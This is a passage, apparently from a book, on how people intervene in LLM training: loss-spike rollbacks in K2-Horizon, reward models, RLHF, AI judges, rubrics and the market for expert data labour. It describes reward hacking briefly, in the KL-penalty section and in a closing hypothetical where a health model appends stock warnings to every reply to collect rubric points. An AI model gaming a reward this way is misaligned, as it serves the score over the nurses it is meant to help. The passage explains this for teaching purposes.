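Over three months, ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs. Engineers caused 9,582 of these incidents, or 17.3%, by stopping a job to change its code or data. Only one type of incident, a GPU error, was more frequent. Some changes made training faster, and others tested new settings or responded to a loss spike.

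The rate of manual restarts differed greatly between two production runs on 9,600 GPUs. A dense model with more than 70 billion weights had 20 restarts in three months, or about seven a month, while a sparse model with more than 200 billion had 31 in one month. Wan and colleagues explain that the software for sparse models is less mature, so engineers add more custom improvements during the run. These changes raised processor efficiency by a quarter in the dense run and by 58% in the sparse one.

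New code also introduces faults. Over one month, jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Engineers' code, rather than hardware, caused 41 of them. ByteRobust can therefore restore an older version automatically, and training continues while the responsible team examines its code.

ByteRobust makes these restarts much faster. On a cluster of more than 16,000 GPUs, it applied a code change in about a minute, compared with 13 minutes for requeuing the whole job. Changes that aren't urgent wait up to 24 hours for a hardware failure, so that one restart can handle both. Faster restarts may well encourage engineers to intervene more often, since a small improvement may justify interrupting the whole cluster for one minute but not for 13. Automation could therefore increase the number of interventions, which would be good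 if the run got faster.

### When the loss jumps

A loss spike is a sudden jump in a loss that had been falling smoothly. An unusual batch of data or a learning rate that is too high can cause one, as can an optimizer that adapts too slowly. AdamW divides each weight's update by an estimate of how large its gradients have recently been. If the gradients suddenly grow, the estimate is out of date, so the update is too large.

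Engineers can wait for the loss to recover, resume from the latest checkpoint, or roll back further. Before resuming, they can also change a setting or skip some data. The OPT team usually lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint. It chose a checkpoint where the scaling factor that protects small gradients from rounding to zero was at least 1, and after which the size of the last layer's outputs shrank instead of growing without limit.

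The team also tried a simpler optimizer, but switched back when progress stalled. Resetting the scaling factor rescued the run from some divergences but not others. The team was experimenting on the main run, and the results were hard to predict, so no one could have written these fixes down as rules beforehand.

### K2-Horizon's monitor

The K2 Team did write a rule, first for *K2-V2* and then with new values for K2-Horizon's largest model. Going back costs training time, and a narrow spike often passes by itself, so the rule responds only to spikes that are both wide and high. The team had found that wide ones sometimes damage the model's performance on tasks. Every 30 minutes, a program reads the last 35 minutes of losses and looks for ten steps in a row that meet two conditions:

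- the loss is above 0.97 at every step
- the loss is above 1.2 at one step or more

If it finds them, it sends the run back to the last checkpoint at or before the first of the ten steps. With checkpoints every 250 steps, a spike that begins at step 84,114 sends the run back to step 84,000. A looser test, with five steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, only notifies the engineers.

These thresholds suit the first phase of the run, whose loss averaged 0.88 near the end. In the second phase, which used different data, the loss started at about 1.10 and was still 0.98 at the end. Normal training would then have met the first condition much of the time, and only the 1.2 limit would have separated spikes from ordinary loss. A change of data can therefore require the retuning that *K2-Horizon* calls for.

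To compare runs afterwards, the team used a score that adjusts to the normal range by itself:

z = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The rolling median is the middle value of the recent losses, over a window of 1% of the run. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of those losses from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes this deviation comparable to a standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a bell curve. Medians are useful here because a few extreme losses hardly change them. A spike episode begins when z rises above 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

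For example, in one spike the loss reached 1.07 when the median was 0.89, and z was about 15. The normal fluctuation was therefore about 0.18 / 15 = 0.012, and any loss above 0.95 would have counted as a spike. The z score is used to describe a run, while the monitor uses fixed thresholds to decide when to act. It did not act on this spike because the spike lasted one step and stayed below 1.2, and training continued unharmed.

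### Forty rollbacks

The team calls it a restart if the run goes back by no more than the 250 steps between checkpoints, and a rollback if it goes back further. Its largest model had 40 rollbacks in 450,000 steps of pre-training. The last column of this table adjusts for the different batch sizes:

| Model | Steps | Rollbacks | Per 100,000 steps | Per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
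| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 43 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 13 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 36B-A4B | 1,100,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 375B-A23B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 29 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| 375B-A23B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 11 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Bigger models weren't consistently less stable. The 7B model had more than three times as many rollbacks as the 32B model, and more per token than the flagship had in phase 2. Its deepest rollback discarded 22,124 steps, or 2% of the run. The data can't fully explain the difference between the 7B and 32B models, because both saw the same batches in the same order. The flagship's improvement in phase 2 is hard to interpret because the team changed the data and reset the optimizer at the same time.

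The team counts rollbacks by distance alone, so the monitor could cause one without any human decision. If the loss rises at step 84,114 but the run continues to step 84,547 before it stops, the monitor's rule takes it back 547 steps, which counts as a rollback. (In the real case, the run went back further, to step 82,001.) An engineer who stops the run and resumes from the latest checkpoint has made a decision, but it isn't counted among the 40 rollbacks.

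The final loss curve for phase 1 leaves out 69% of the spike episodes the team counted. There were 83 episodes on the path that led to the final weights and 184 on branches the team abandoned by going back to an earlier point in training. The 184 include repeats, because the team counted a spike again each time it returned on a replay.

In K2-V2's run, the vast majority of loss spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the K2-Horizon runs with a constant learning rate, only 43% to 67% of spikes came that early, compared with 91% for the 0.9B model, the only one whose learning rate fell during pre-training. The K2 Team suspects that the constant rate kept spikes going until late in the run. But the 0.9B model was also the smallest and trained on the least text, so the comparison doesn't establish that the learning rate was the cause. With a constant rate, people don't have to fix the length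 of the run in advance, but if the team is right, they may have to watch it closely until the end.

Mid-training, the next stage, used more heavily selected data and had 30 restarts and three rollbacks in 57,000 steps. The team describes it as more stable, and the spikes were smaller and the rollbacks went back fewer steps. It had 5.3 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, slightly more than phase 2, but three rollbacks are too few to give a reliable rate.

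### Stuck at step 199,500

A recurring loss spike in phase 1 was one problem the monitor left to people. The loss jumped from its usual level of around 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555, so the run went back to the checkpoint at step 199,500. The loss soon jumped again at almost the same place. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and the loss spiked within the next few steps in five of them.

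A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point. Four later resumes at step 199,500 also passed it, which suggests that the saved model state was at fault, not just the text that came next. But new spikes appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, but it made progress again only after a rollback to step 200,000.

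The run therefore went back to an earlier point more than fifty times within about a thousand steps. Nearly all of these restarts were too short to count among the 40 rollbacks, but each still took up the cluster.

The K2 Team deliberately lets the monitor resume from the same checkpoint without limit. If a run keeps failing at one step, an engineer can infer that the checkpoint is suspect and decide how far to go back. A program could instead go back further after each failure, but it might discard thousands of good steps when discarding a few hundred would have been enough. The team evidently preferred dozens of futile resumes to that risk. Those resumes are expensive on a cluster of this size, and a limit of, say, five attempts followed by an alarm would have left the decision with an engineer at a lower cost.

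An earlier warning would help, but the team didn't find a good one. It tested whether gradient size predicts spikes and found that a spike was more likely after unusually large gradients, but only within the next ten steps. A rise that late may already be part of the spike. Gradient size 11 to 100 steps before a spike didn't measurably help predict it.

### Preventing spikes

The most common safeguard is gradient clipping. If the gradient's overall size exceeds a limit, the program shrinks it to the limit and keeps its direction:

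clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, limit / size of gradient)

Gradient clipping scales down any gradient that exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of size 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size. Early in OPT's training, the team lowered the limit from 1.0 to 0.3 and found that this helped. K2-Horizon used a limit of 1.0 throughout. In the flagship's training, clipping took effect in about 1.5% of steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2. Clipping may have prevented some loss spikes, but it clearly didn't prevent all of them.

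Other methods work on attention. For each token, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a list called a key for each earlier token. The comparison produces a score:

score = (query · key) / √d

Here d is the length of the lists, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the scores become very large, the network attends almost only to the top-scoring token, and a small change in the weights can switch it to another. Normalising the attention inputs prevents this by rescaling every query and key so that its entries have a typical size of 1. With d = 128, no score can then be larger than √128, or about 11, unless the network learns an extra factor that scales the scores up again.

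MuonClip, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI used to train its Kimi K2 model in 2025, builds a similar limit into the Muon optimizer. After each update, it checks the largest score in each part of the attention mechanism. It shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys only in the parts where that score exceeds the limit, which brings the score back down. Both safeguards work at every step once people have designed them, but with MuonClip someone still has to choose the limit.

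For four of its models, the K2 Team changed the normalisation between layers. The usual method divides a list of d numbers by their typical size. If one number is much larger than the rest, it can still be almost as large as √d after the division, and this limit grows with the width of the network. The team's version splits the list into groups and normalises each one separately. This lowers the limit from 64 to 32 for the 7B model, which has a width of 4,096 and uses four groups. The rollback counts don't support *K2-Horizon*'s claim that grouping substantially improved stability. The 7B model had 43 rollbacks with grouping, while of the two models without it, the flagship was troubled and the 0.9B was mostly stable. A fair test would require training the same model with and without grouping.

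Teams can also prevent instability by choosing the batch size, data and hyperparameters carefully before a run, in the hope of having less work to do during it. Meta started Llama 3 405B with a batch of 4 million tokens and doubled it twice during training, because small batches made the early steps more stable. The OPT team left out parts of a text collection that had caused sudden jumps in gradient size in a model with 1.3 billion weights. The K2 Team found on small models that a badly tuned τ, the quantity that links learning rate and weight decay, makes spikes more frequent.

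### Runs without rollbacks

Several developers report large runs that hardly needed this kind of repair. The BLOOM team saw one loss spike, from which the model quickly recovered, and said its run needed less human intervention than comparable projects such as OPT. Meta reported few spikes for Llama 3 405B and no interventions to correct divergence. DeepSeek said it trained DeepSeek-V3 without a rollback or an irrecoverable loss spike, and Moonshot AI reported no loss spikes for Kimi K2.

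K2-Horizon's flagship resembles DeepSeek-V3. Both are sparse models with experts of the same general design, trained on similar amounts of text (15.1 trillion and 14.8 trillion tokens, respectively), and the K2 Team started from DeepSeek's batch size. The flagship still had 40 rollbacks, so another team can't expect a smooth run just from copying the general approach.

The claims are still plausible. K2-Horizon's 3.7B model trained on 22 trillion tokens with a single rollback of 453 steps, so a run with none is believable. But the K2 Team trained the 7B model with much the same methods and had 43 rollbacks. Even a clean run is therefore weak evidence that a particular technique, such as MuonClip, made it clean. Only repeated runs with and without the technique could show that, and nobody is likely to pay for them at full size.

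DeepSeek's claim allows for spikes that the model recovered from by itself. Moonshot's claim is stronger, but it depends on what counts as a spike. By the K2 Team's score, the very stable 3.7B model had 225 spike episodes on the path to its final weights. Some of these would be hard to see on an ordinary plot of the loss, so a fair comparison with Kimi K2 would require applying the same score to its loss at every step. The K2 Team published its training logs, so outsiders can recount its spikes and rollbacks. For the other models, the claims quoted here are the developers' own summaries.

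A run without rollbacks can still need a lot of intervention. During Llama 3's pre-training, Meta increased the share of non-English text and mathematics, added more recent web pages, and reduced the share of data it had come to consider low quality. People had to check the model's progress and decide what data to train it on next, although none of these changes repaired a divergence.

### Letting a person or a language model steer

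The monitor can only send a run back to a checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues built a control panel for *Interactive Training* that also lets someone change the settings, and tried it in three case studies.

The first was the trial with GPT-2, in which an expert adjusted the learning rate while watching the loss and beat a fixed schedule that started at 10⁻⁵ and fell steadily to zero. The researchers compared the expert only with this schedule, so a better one might have done as well without anybody watching. An engineer could have found it with a few automatic trials, which take little compute for a model this small.

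In the second study, a language model took the expert's place. The researchers deliberately set GPT-2's learning rate to 5 × 10⁻³, 500 times the starting rate in the first study, and turned off the schedule. At every step, OpenAI's o4-mini received a text summary of the recent losses and learning rates and chose to double the rate, halve it or leave it alone. It halved the rate in time for training to recover, while a run that kept the excessive rate did badly. The three choices gave it enough control, since nine halvings bring the rate down to about 10⁻⁵.

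This test was easy because the learning rate was far too high from the start, the remedy was one of three options, and the comparison run had no way to correct itself. A short program that halves the rate whenever the loss stops falling might have done just as well, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the agent with one. They also point out that AI agents' training data may include few examples of this kind of work.

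The third study used NeuralOS, the network that imitates a computer's screen. It had trained for two months on scripted interactions before the researchers put it online. They then added recordings of real users, about 88,000 changes from one screen image to the next, while training was still running, and regularly updated the online version. The model got better at things users often did, such as opening the Firefox browser and creating folders. The researchers show this with selected examples rather than a score, and they didn't test whether stopping the run, adding the same data and restarting would have worked as well. The panel clearly makes such changes more convenient, but the trial doesn't show whether it makes the model better.

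All three studies used much smaller models than K2-Horizon's flagship, and none involved a cluster where one bad decision wastes thousands of GPU hours. The language model also had no option to roll back. Near step 199,500, the decision that got the run going again was how far to roll back, which a choice between doubling and halving the learning rate would not have included.

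## Human labels, demonstrations and preferences

A network's training examples determine what it learns. The six people at the health agency now have a pre-trained model that can continue Swahili and English text. The agency's nurses and doctors have to teach it to answer questions, which they can do with labels, demonstrations or comparisons.

To label a patient's message, a nurse reads it and marks it "urgent" or "not urgent". Training then lowers the network's loss on her label. Labels are quick to make, but they only suit tasks with a short list of possible answers.

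For a demonstration, a human labeler writes the whole reply, and the model learns to predict it token by token, as in pre-training. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning. A careful reply may take twenty minutes to write, and the model learns the labeler's mistakes as well as her knowledge.

For a comparison, the model writes two replies and a doctor picks the better one. Choosing is faster than writing a reply, and a doctor can recognise a reply that is better than any she would have written. But her choice doesn't record how much better the chosen reply is, or whether both are dangerous.

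### Turning comparisons into a score

Doctors can't compare every pair of replies the model will ever write, so developers train a reward model, a second network that reads a question and a reply and gives the reply a score. The usual method comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 described a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It gives each reply a positive strength s and assumes that replies win in proportion to their strengths:

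P(a preferred to b) = s(a) / (s(a) + s(b))

A network can output any number, including a negative one, so we write the strength as s = e^r, where r is the network's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(a) gives

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5.

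Suppose the reward model scores reply a at 1.2 and reply b at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a doctor will prefer reply a with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 0.69. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the doctor's actual choice. If she picks reply a, the loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If she picks reply b, the loss is −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17, and the program makes a larger correction. In that second case, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is 0.69 in size. If we could adjust the scores directly with a learning rate of 0.5, the score of reply a would fall by 0.345 to 0.855 and that of reply b would rise by the same amount to 0.745. The predicted probability that she prefers reply a would then be only 0.53. In practice, the program changes the network's weights, which affect the scores of all replies, so the reward model can also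 score replies that no doctor has seen.

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change them, so a score of 3 doesn't by itself mean that a reply is safe. The formula also assumes that all the judges share one scale. If half of them strongly prefer short replies and the other half strongly prefer detailed ones, the model learns a difference of about zero, as it would if none of them had a preference.

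Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

adjusted reward = r(answer) − β × ln(probability under new model / probability under original model)

With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 2.0 and has become eight times as likely has an adjusted reward of about 1.8. If it has become 20 million times as likely, which can happen with a long answer, its adjusted reward is only about 0.3. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from replies similar to the original model's, and its scores for very different text may be wrong. Without the penalty, the model can learn to produce text that scores well for bad reasons, a form of reward hacking.

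*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This saves engineers some work, but the doctors still have to make the same comparisons.

### How much teaching InstructGPT and Llama 2 took

OpenAI used all of these steps to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs. Training used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with rankings. The final reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without human answers.

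For each ranking, a contractor ordered four to nine outputs. That gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, so the rankings contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in total. The effect was large for so little data. Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so even a perfect reward model couldn't have predicted every choice.

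Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and about 1.4 million comparisons. That is only slightly more than the most pairs that InstructGPT's rankings could have produced, but ranking a few answers produces many pairs, while each of Meta's comparisons needed two answers of its own. Meta's annotators therefore read about 2.8 million answers, roughly ten to twenty times as many as OpenAI's.

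Meta stopped collecting demonstrations partly because the model's own answers were often as good as those the annotators wrote. It had annotators compare the model's answers instead. Meta collected these comparisons in weekly batches, because a reward model trained on an old version's answers becomes less accurate as the language model changes. Annotators also rated how much better their chosen answer was. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted their choice about 81% of the time when they called the answer significantly better, and about 55% when they saw almost no difference. The second figure is barely above chance, probably because the answers differed so little.

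### Getting more from fewer labels

Pre-training reduces the need for labels more than any other method. It is a form of self-supervised learning, in which the network predicts a hidden part of the data, so nobody has to supply the answers. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to speech. After training on 53,000 hours of recordings without transcripts, its network needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to get about 95% of words right on a test of clear English. People still had to speak for those 53,000 hours, and someone had to choose the collection. That is a problem for our six people because there are far fewer recordings of Swahili-speaking nurses than of English audiobooks.

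Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which examples people label. Suppose the agency has 10,000 messages from patients and a nurse has labelled 200 of them. A program trains a classifier on these 200, then gives her the messages that are hardest to classify, such as those with a predicted chance of being urgent close to 50%. Once she has labelled them, the program retrains the classifier and repeats the process. Other versions train several classifiers and give her the messages that the classifiers label differently. The most uncertain messages are often nearly identical, so a good program also picks a varied batch.

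The nurse still supplies every label, and the messages she sees are harder than average, so cutting the number of labels by 80% cuts her time by less than 80%. The method can also miss errors that the classifier makes with confidence. If none of the first 200 messages mentions pesticide, the classifier may rate a poisoning as 2% likely to be urgent, and the method may never select it for labelling. Someone also has to label a random sample to find such errors and measure accuracy.

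In weak supervision, people write rough rules instead of labeling each example. A nurse sorting messages might write that "can't breathe" means urgent, that a question about opening hours means not urgent, and that a message ending in thanks usually isn't urgent. Suppose these rules are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, and one message triggers all three. If urgent and other messages are equally common and the rules err independently, the odds that the message is urgent are 9 ÷ (7/3 × 6/4) ≈ 2.6 to 1, or 72%. A program can estimate labels for thousands of messages this way and train a network on them.

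*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) uses rules written by experts to label data, and estimates each rule's accuracy without correct labels, from how often the rules agree. In a user study, experts built models 2.8 times as fast as by hand labelling, and the models scored 45.5% higher on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labels. The method works when an expert can put what she knows into rules, so it won't help much with deciding whether a reply is kind.

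### Letting a model judge

An AI model can take over the comparisons too. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried this in *Constitutional AI*, using 16 principles they had written about avoiding harm. A model answered provocative requests, criticised each answer against one of the principles and rewrote it. Training on the rewritten answers produced a less harmful model. This model then wrote pairs of answers, another model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices in the usual way.

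The AI supplied about 183,000 comparisons on harmlessness. The same reward model used 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, and people had written 42,000 of the provocative requests. People also judged the finished models. So the method replaced human labels for only one quality, harmlessness, after the researchers had defined it in writing. It also spared people from reading much disturbing text.

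In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) replaced all the human comparisons with AI judgements for one task, writing summaries. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human judgements. In a direct comparison between the two trained models, neither was clearly better.

AI judges agree with people about ordinary chat answers roughly as often as people agree with each other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 matched human experts' choices 85% of the time, while the experts matched each other 81% of the time. But GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases when the order of the two answers was swapped. Two weaker judges almost always preferred answers that had been made longer by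 repeating their own points in different words.

GPT-4 was also poor at marking mathematics. In a test of 20 cases, it misjudged 14, including questions it could solve, because the wrong answer it was marking misled it. Giving it a correct solution first reduced the errors to 3. Today's models are much stronger at mathematics, so the figure of 14 is out of date. Providing a correct solution still helps wherever a judge may be unreliable on the subject, but someone has to supply that solution.

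Specialist subjects are harder for AI judges. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski et al., 2024) compared AI judges with professionals. The judges agreed with dietitians on 68% of overall preferences and with mental-health experts on 64%, where guessing would give about 50%. Those judges are two years old, and professionals disagree among themselves. Even so, our six people shouldn't assume that a judge that works for general chat can also choose between two replies about a child's medicine. They could have doctors compare a few hundred pairs, see where the AI judge disagrees with them, and reserve the doctors for those kinds of question.

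Some comparisons don't need a human or a model to judge them. After long training on agent tasks, the two *K2-Horizon* models with 3.7 and 7 billion weights tended to get stuck repeating themselves. The K2 Team trained them briefly on preference pairs built from their own looping outputs. A program can detect a loop, so nobody has to read the answers to know which is worse.

### Text that models write

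A model can also write the examples. This synthetic data includes rewritten web pages, invented dialogues and worked solutions to problems that another model made up. The published collections behind *K2-Horizon*'s roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens include mathematical solutions and dialogues, reasoning about computer code, and examples of planning and games.

The amount of synthetic text is large, but the K2 Team still chose a mix that relied heavily on web text. It compared mixes by predicting their benchmark scores at full scale, because the mix that scored best in small trial models might not have been the best for the full-size model. People chose those benchmarks, designed the programs that wrote the synthetic text, and removed test questions from the training data. Much of the synthetic text also started from something people had written, such as a web page or a problem.

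In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced nonsense. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this setup is unrealistic, since developers don't throw away their old data. When they added each generation's text to the original human text, quality no longer collapsed. Both results fit the way K2-Horizon mixed its data. They imply that a developer who runs out of new human text can keep reusing the text it already has. They do not imply that synthetic text can supply facts nobody has written down, such as how a particular clinic stores its vaccines.

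### Checking answers by program

When a program can check an answer, people don't have to judge it. The best-known example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model without first showing it any demonstrations. A verifier checked the model's final answers to mathematical problems against known solutions, or ran its code against tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

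For each question, the model wrote a group of 16 answers, and training compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A verifier can mark answers indefinitely, but as the model improves, more of the old questions become useless and someone has to find harder ones.

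R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, which DeepSeek presented as its main product, the team first collected thousands of worked examples, partly by having people clean up R1-Zero's output. It later trained the model on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others on subjects such as writing and factual questions. Models wrote most of these examples. The team also used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, because no program can check these qualities against a known solution.

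R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason without human demonstrations or preferences in post-training. People still supplied the questions and their solutions, and its pre-training text contained much human reasoning. The K2 Team used verifiers for a wider range of work. The team trained separate versions of its flagship model on search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while recognizing when not to answer. The model worked in a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), with a search engine, or with a simulated user. People had to build each of these setups and decide what counted as success.

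### From marking answers to writing tests

Much human work in post-training has therefore moved from judging answers to preparing tasks and ways to mark the answers. For open questions, this usually means writing a rubric, a list of criteria with points. For a nurse's question about a child's fever, doctors writing the rubric might give 7 points for asking the child's weight, 5 for explaining when to go to hospital, 3 for plain language, and −10 for suggesting an adult dose. A reply that asks the weight in plain language but suggests an adult dose and doesn't explain when to go to hospital gets 7 + 3 − 10 = 0 out of 15. An AI judge only has to decide whether each criterion applies, which is easier than deciding which of two replies is better overall.

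For *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, write 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 health conversations. On a set of common criteria, an AI judge was closer to the physicians' consensus than the average physician was in five of seven subject areas. This is much better than the figures for dietitians and mental-health experts. The judge was a newer model, and its task was easier because physicians had already decided what mattered.

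Writing a rubric takes longer than marking an answer, but a team can reuse the rubric. Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to mark a reply and 40 minutes to write a question with its rubric. If the agency's model makes 16 attempts at each of 500 questions and repeats this ten times during training, it produces 80,000 replies. Marking them by hand would take about 2,700 hours, while writing the questions and rubrics would take about 330. The doctors would save almost 90% of their time, but they could no longer hand the job to someone with less training. A mistake also does more harm, because a badly chosen criterion affects every reply that the judge marks with it.

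People build practice environments for AI agents. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) reports that Deeptune spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise professional work in. Foody runs Mercor, which bought Deeptune in 2026. Such an environment can produce tasks and mark the agents' work without a person present, but programmers have to copy the software, and people who know the job have to define a correct result.

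### What developers pay for human experts

The companies that supply human data are growing fast, which suggests that training still needs it. Mercor, one of the largest, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to help train models, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). In November 2026, Foody announced a $750 million investment in Mercor at a $20 billion valuation.

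The most detailed figures on Mercor's business come from The Information, a technology news site that saw one of Mercor's financial documents. A Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), gives revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, the large general models that other products build on. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million for the six months, or $2.3 million a day.

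In February, Mercor was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, according to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider. That is only about $50 a day each, although experts earned up to $100 an hour, so most contractors must have worked a few hours a week or had long gaps between projects. Business Insider also surveyed more than 60 people around the world who do this kind of work. It can bring in thousands of dollars a month, but many found it monotonous, chaotic or sometimes morally draining.

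Foody gives a much larger number, "more than five million experts in our network getting paid". If five million people had shared the $410 million paid to contractors in the first half of the year, they would have received about $80 each on average. The number probably includes everyone who has signed up. Total pay is a better measure of the work done. If nobody earned more than $100 an hour, $410 million bought at least 4.1 million hours, which is about 4,000 people working full time for half a year. At an average of $50 an hour, it would be about 8,000 people.

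Mercor's competitors are growing too, so it isn't just taking business from them. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that annualised revenue at micro1, a smaller supplier, rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, and that Handshake's passed $1 billion earlier in 2026. These figures include the money paid to experts, and micro1 keeps only about $150 million to $200 million of its $500 million. They also come from private companies and unnamed sources. Innodata, a listed company that has to publish its accounts, sells data and model evaluation. Its first-quarter revenue was $90.1 million, up 54% from a year earlier, according to IBTimes Australia's *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins* (2026).

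Chinese developers buy human data from American suppliers too. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with them, according to Forbes figures in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That estimate doesn't separate practice environments from other data. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants more of this business and plans to open an office in Asia next year.

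All this is still small compared with what developers spend on computing. Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). Mercor's revenue from all its customers in the same months was about 7% of that. Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving its own customers, so the gap for training alone is smaller. Some researchers expect spending on data to catch up with spending on computing, according to Inc. Russia.

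### Fewer judgements per model, more work in total

These suppliers can grow even as AI judges and verifiers save human work. Suppose a developer needs 100 hours of expert work for each field it wants a model to handle, and covers three fields. If new methods cut this to 20 hours per field and the developer expands to thirty fields, human work per field falls by 80%, but the total doubles from 300 hours to 600.

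There is plenty of room for such growth. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 public benchmarks for AI agents covered 208 of 923 American occupations with at least five test questions each. They covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells benchmarks, so it has a reason to find gaps, and developers may have private tests for some of the missing jobs. Still, a developer that wants its model to do the work of a midwife or a pharmacist will need midwives or pharmacists to say what good work is.

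Revenue is an imperfect measure of this labour. An hour of a lawyer's time costs far more than an hour of simple labelling, so spending could rise while hours fall. Suppliers also sell the same data more than once, so one expert's work can train several companies' models. This reduces the human work per model without any improvement in how models learn. The supplier micro1 earns a gross margin of 80–90% on ready-made datasets that it can sell to several customers. It also generates some of its data, such as descriptions of videos, automatically.

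Some researchers think practice environments will replace human feedback for certain tasks, and Mercor's purchase of Deeptune protects it if they are right. According to 茄子, Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If payments to experts remain its main cost, they would fall from about 67 cents to 44 cents of each dollar of revenue. Total payments to experts would still rise if revenue grew by a little over half in that period, and revenue in the first half of 2026 was up by more than that from a year earlier.

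## Correcting unwanted behaviour in a trained model

The rubrics, tests and practice environments that experts build only approximate what a developer wants, and training improves whatever they measure. Suppose the health agency's doctors, thinking of sick children, give 5 points to any reply that explains when to go to hospital. During reinforcement learning, the model learns to get these points by ending every reply with the same two sentences about danger signs, even when a nurse has asked how to reset her password. The average score rises, and the nurses soon stop reading the warnings. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. The training loop has worked as designed and the reward curve shows only improvement, so someone has to discover the problem by other means.

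Examples can also be a poor stand-in. If every demonstration answers the question, the model gets no practice in admitting that it doesn't know.

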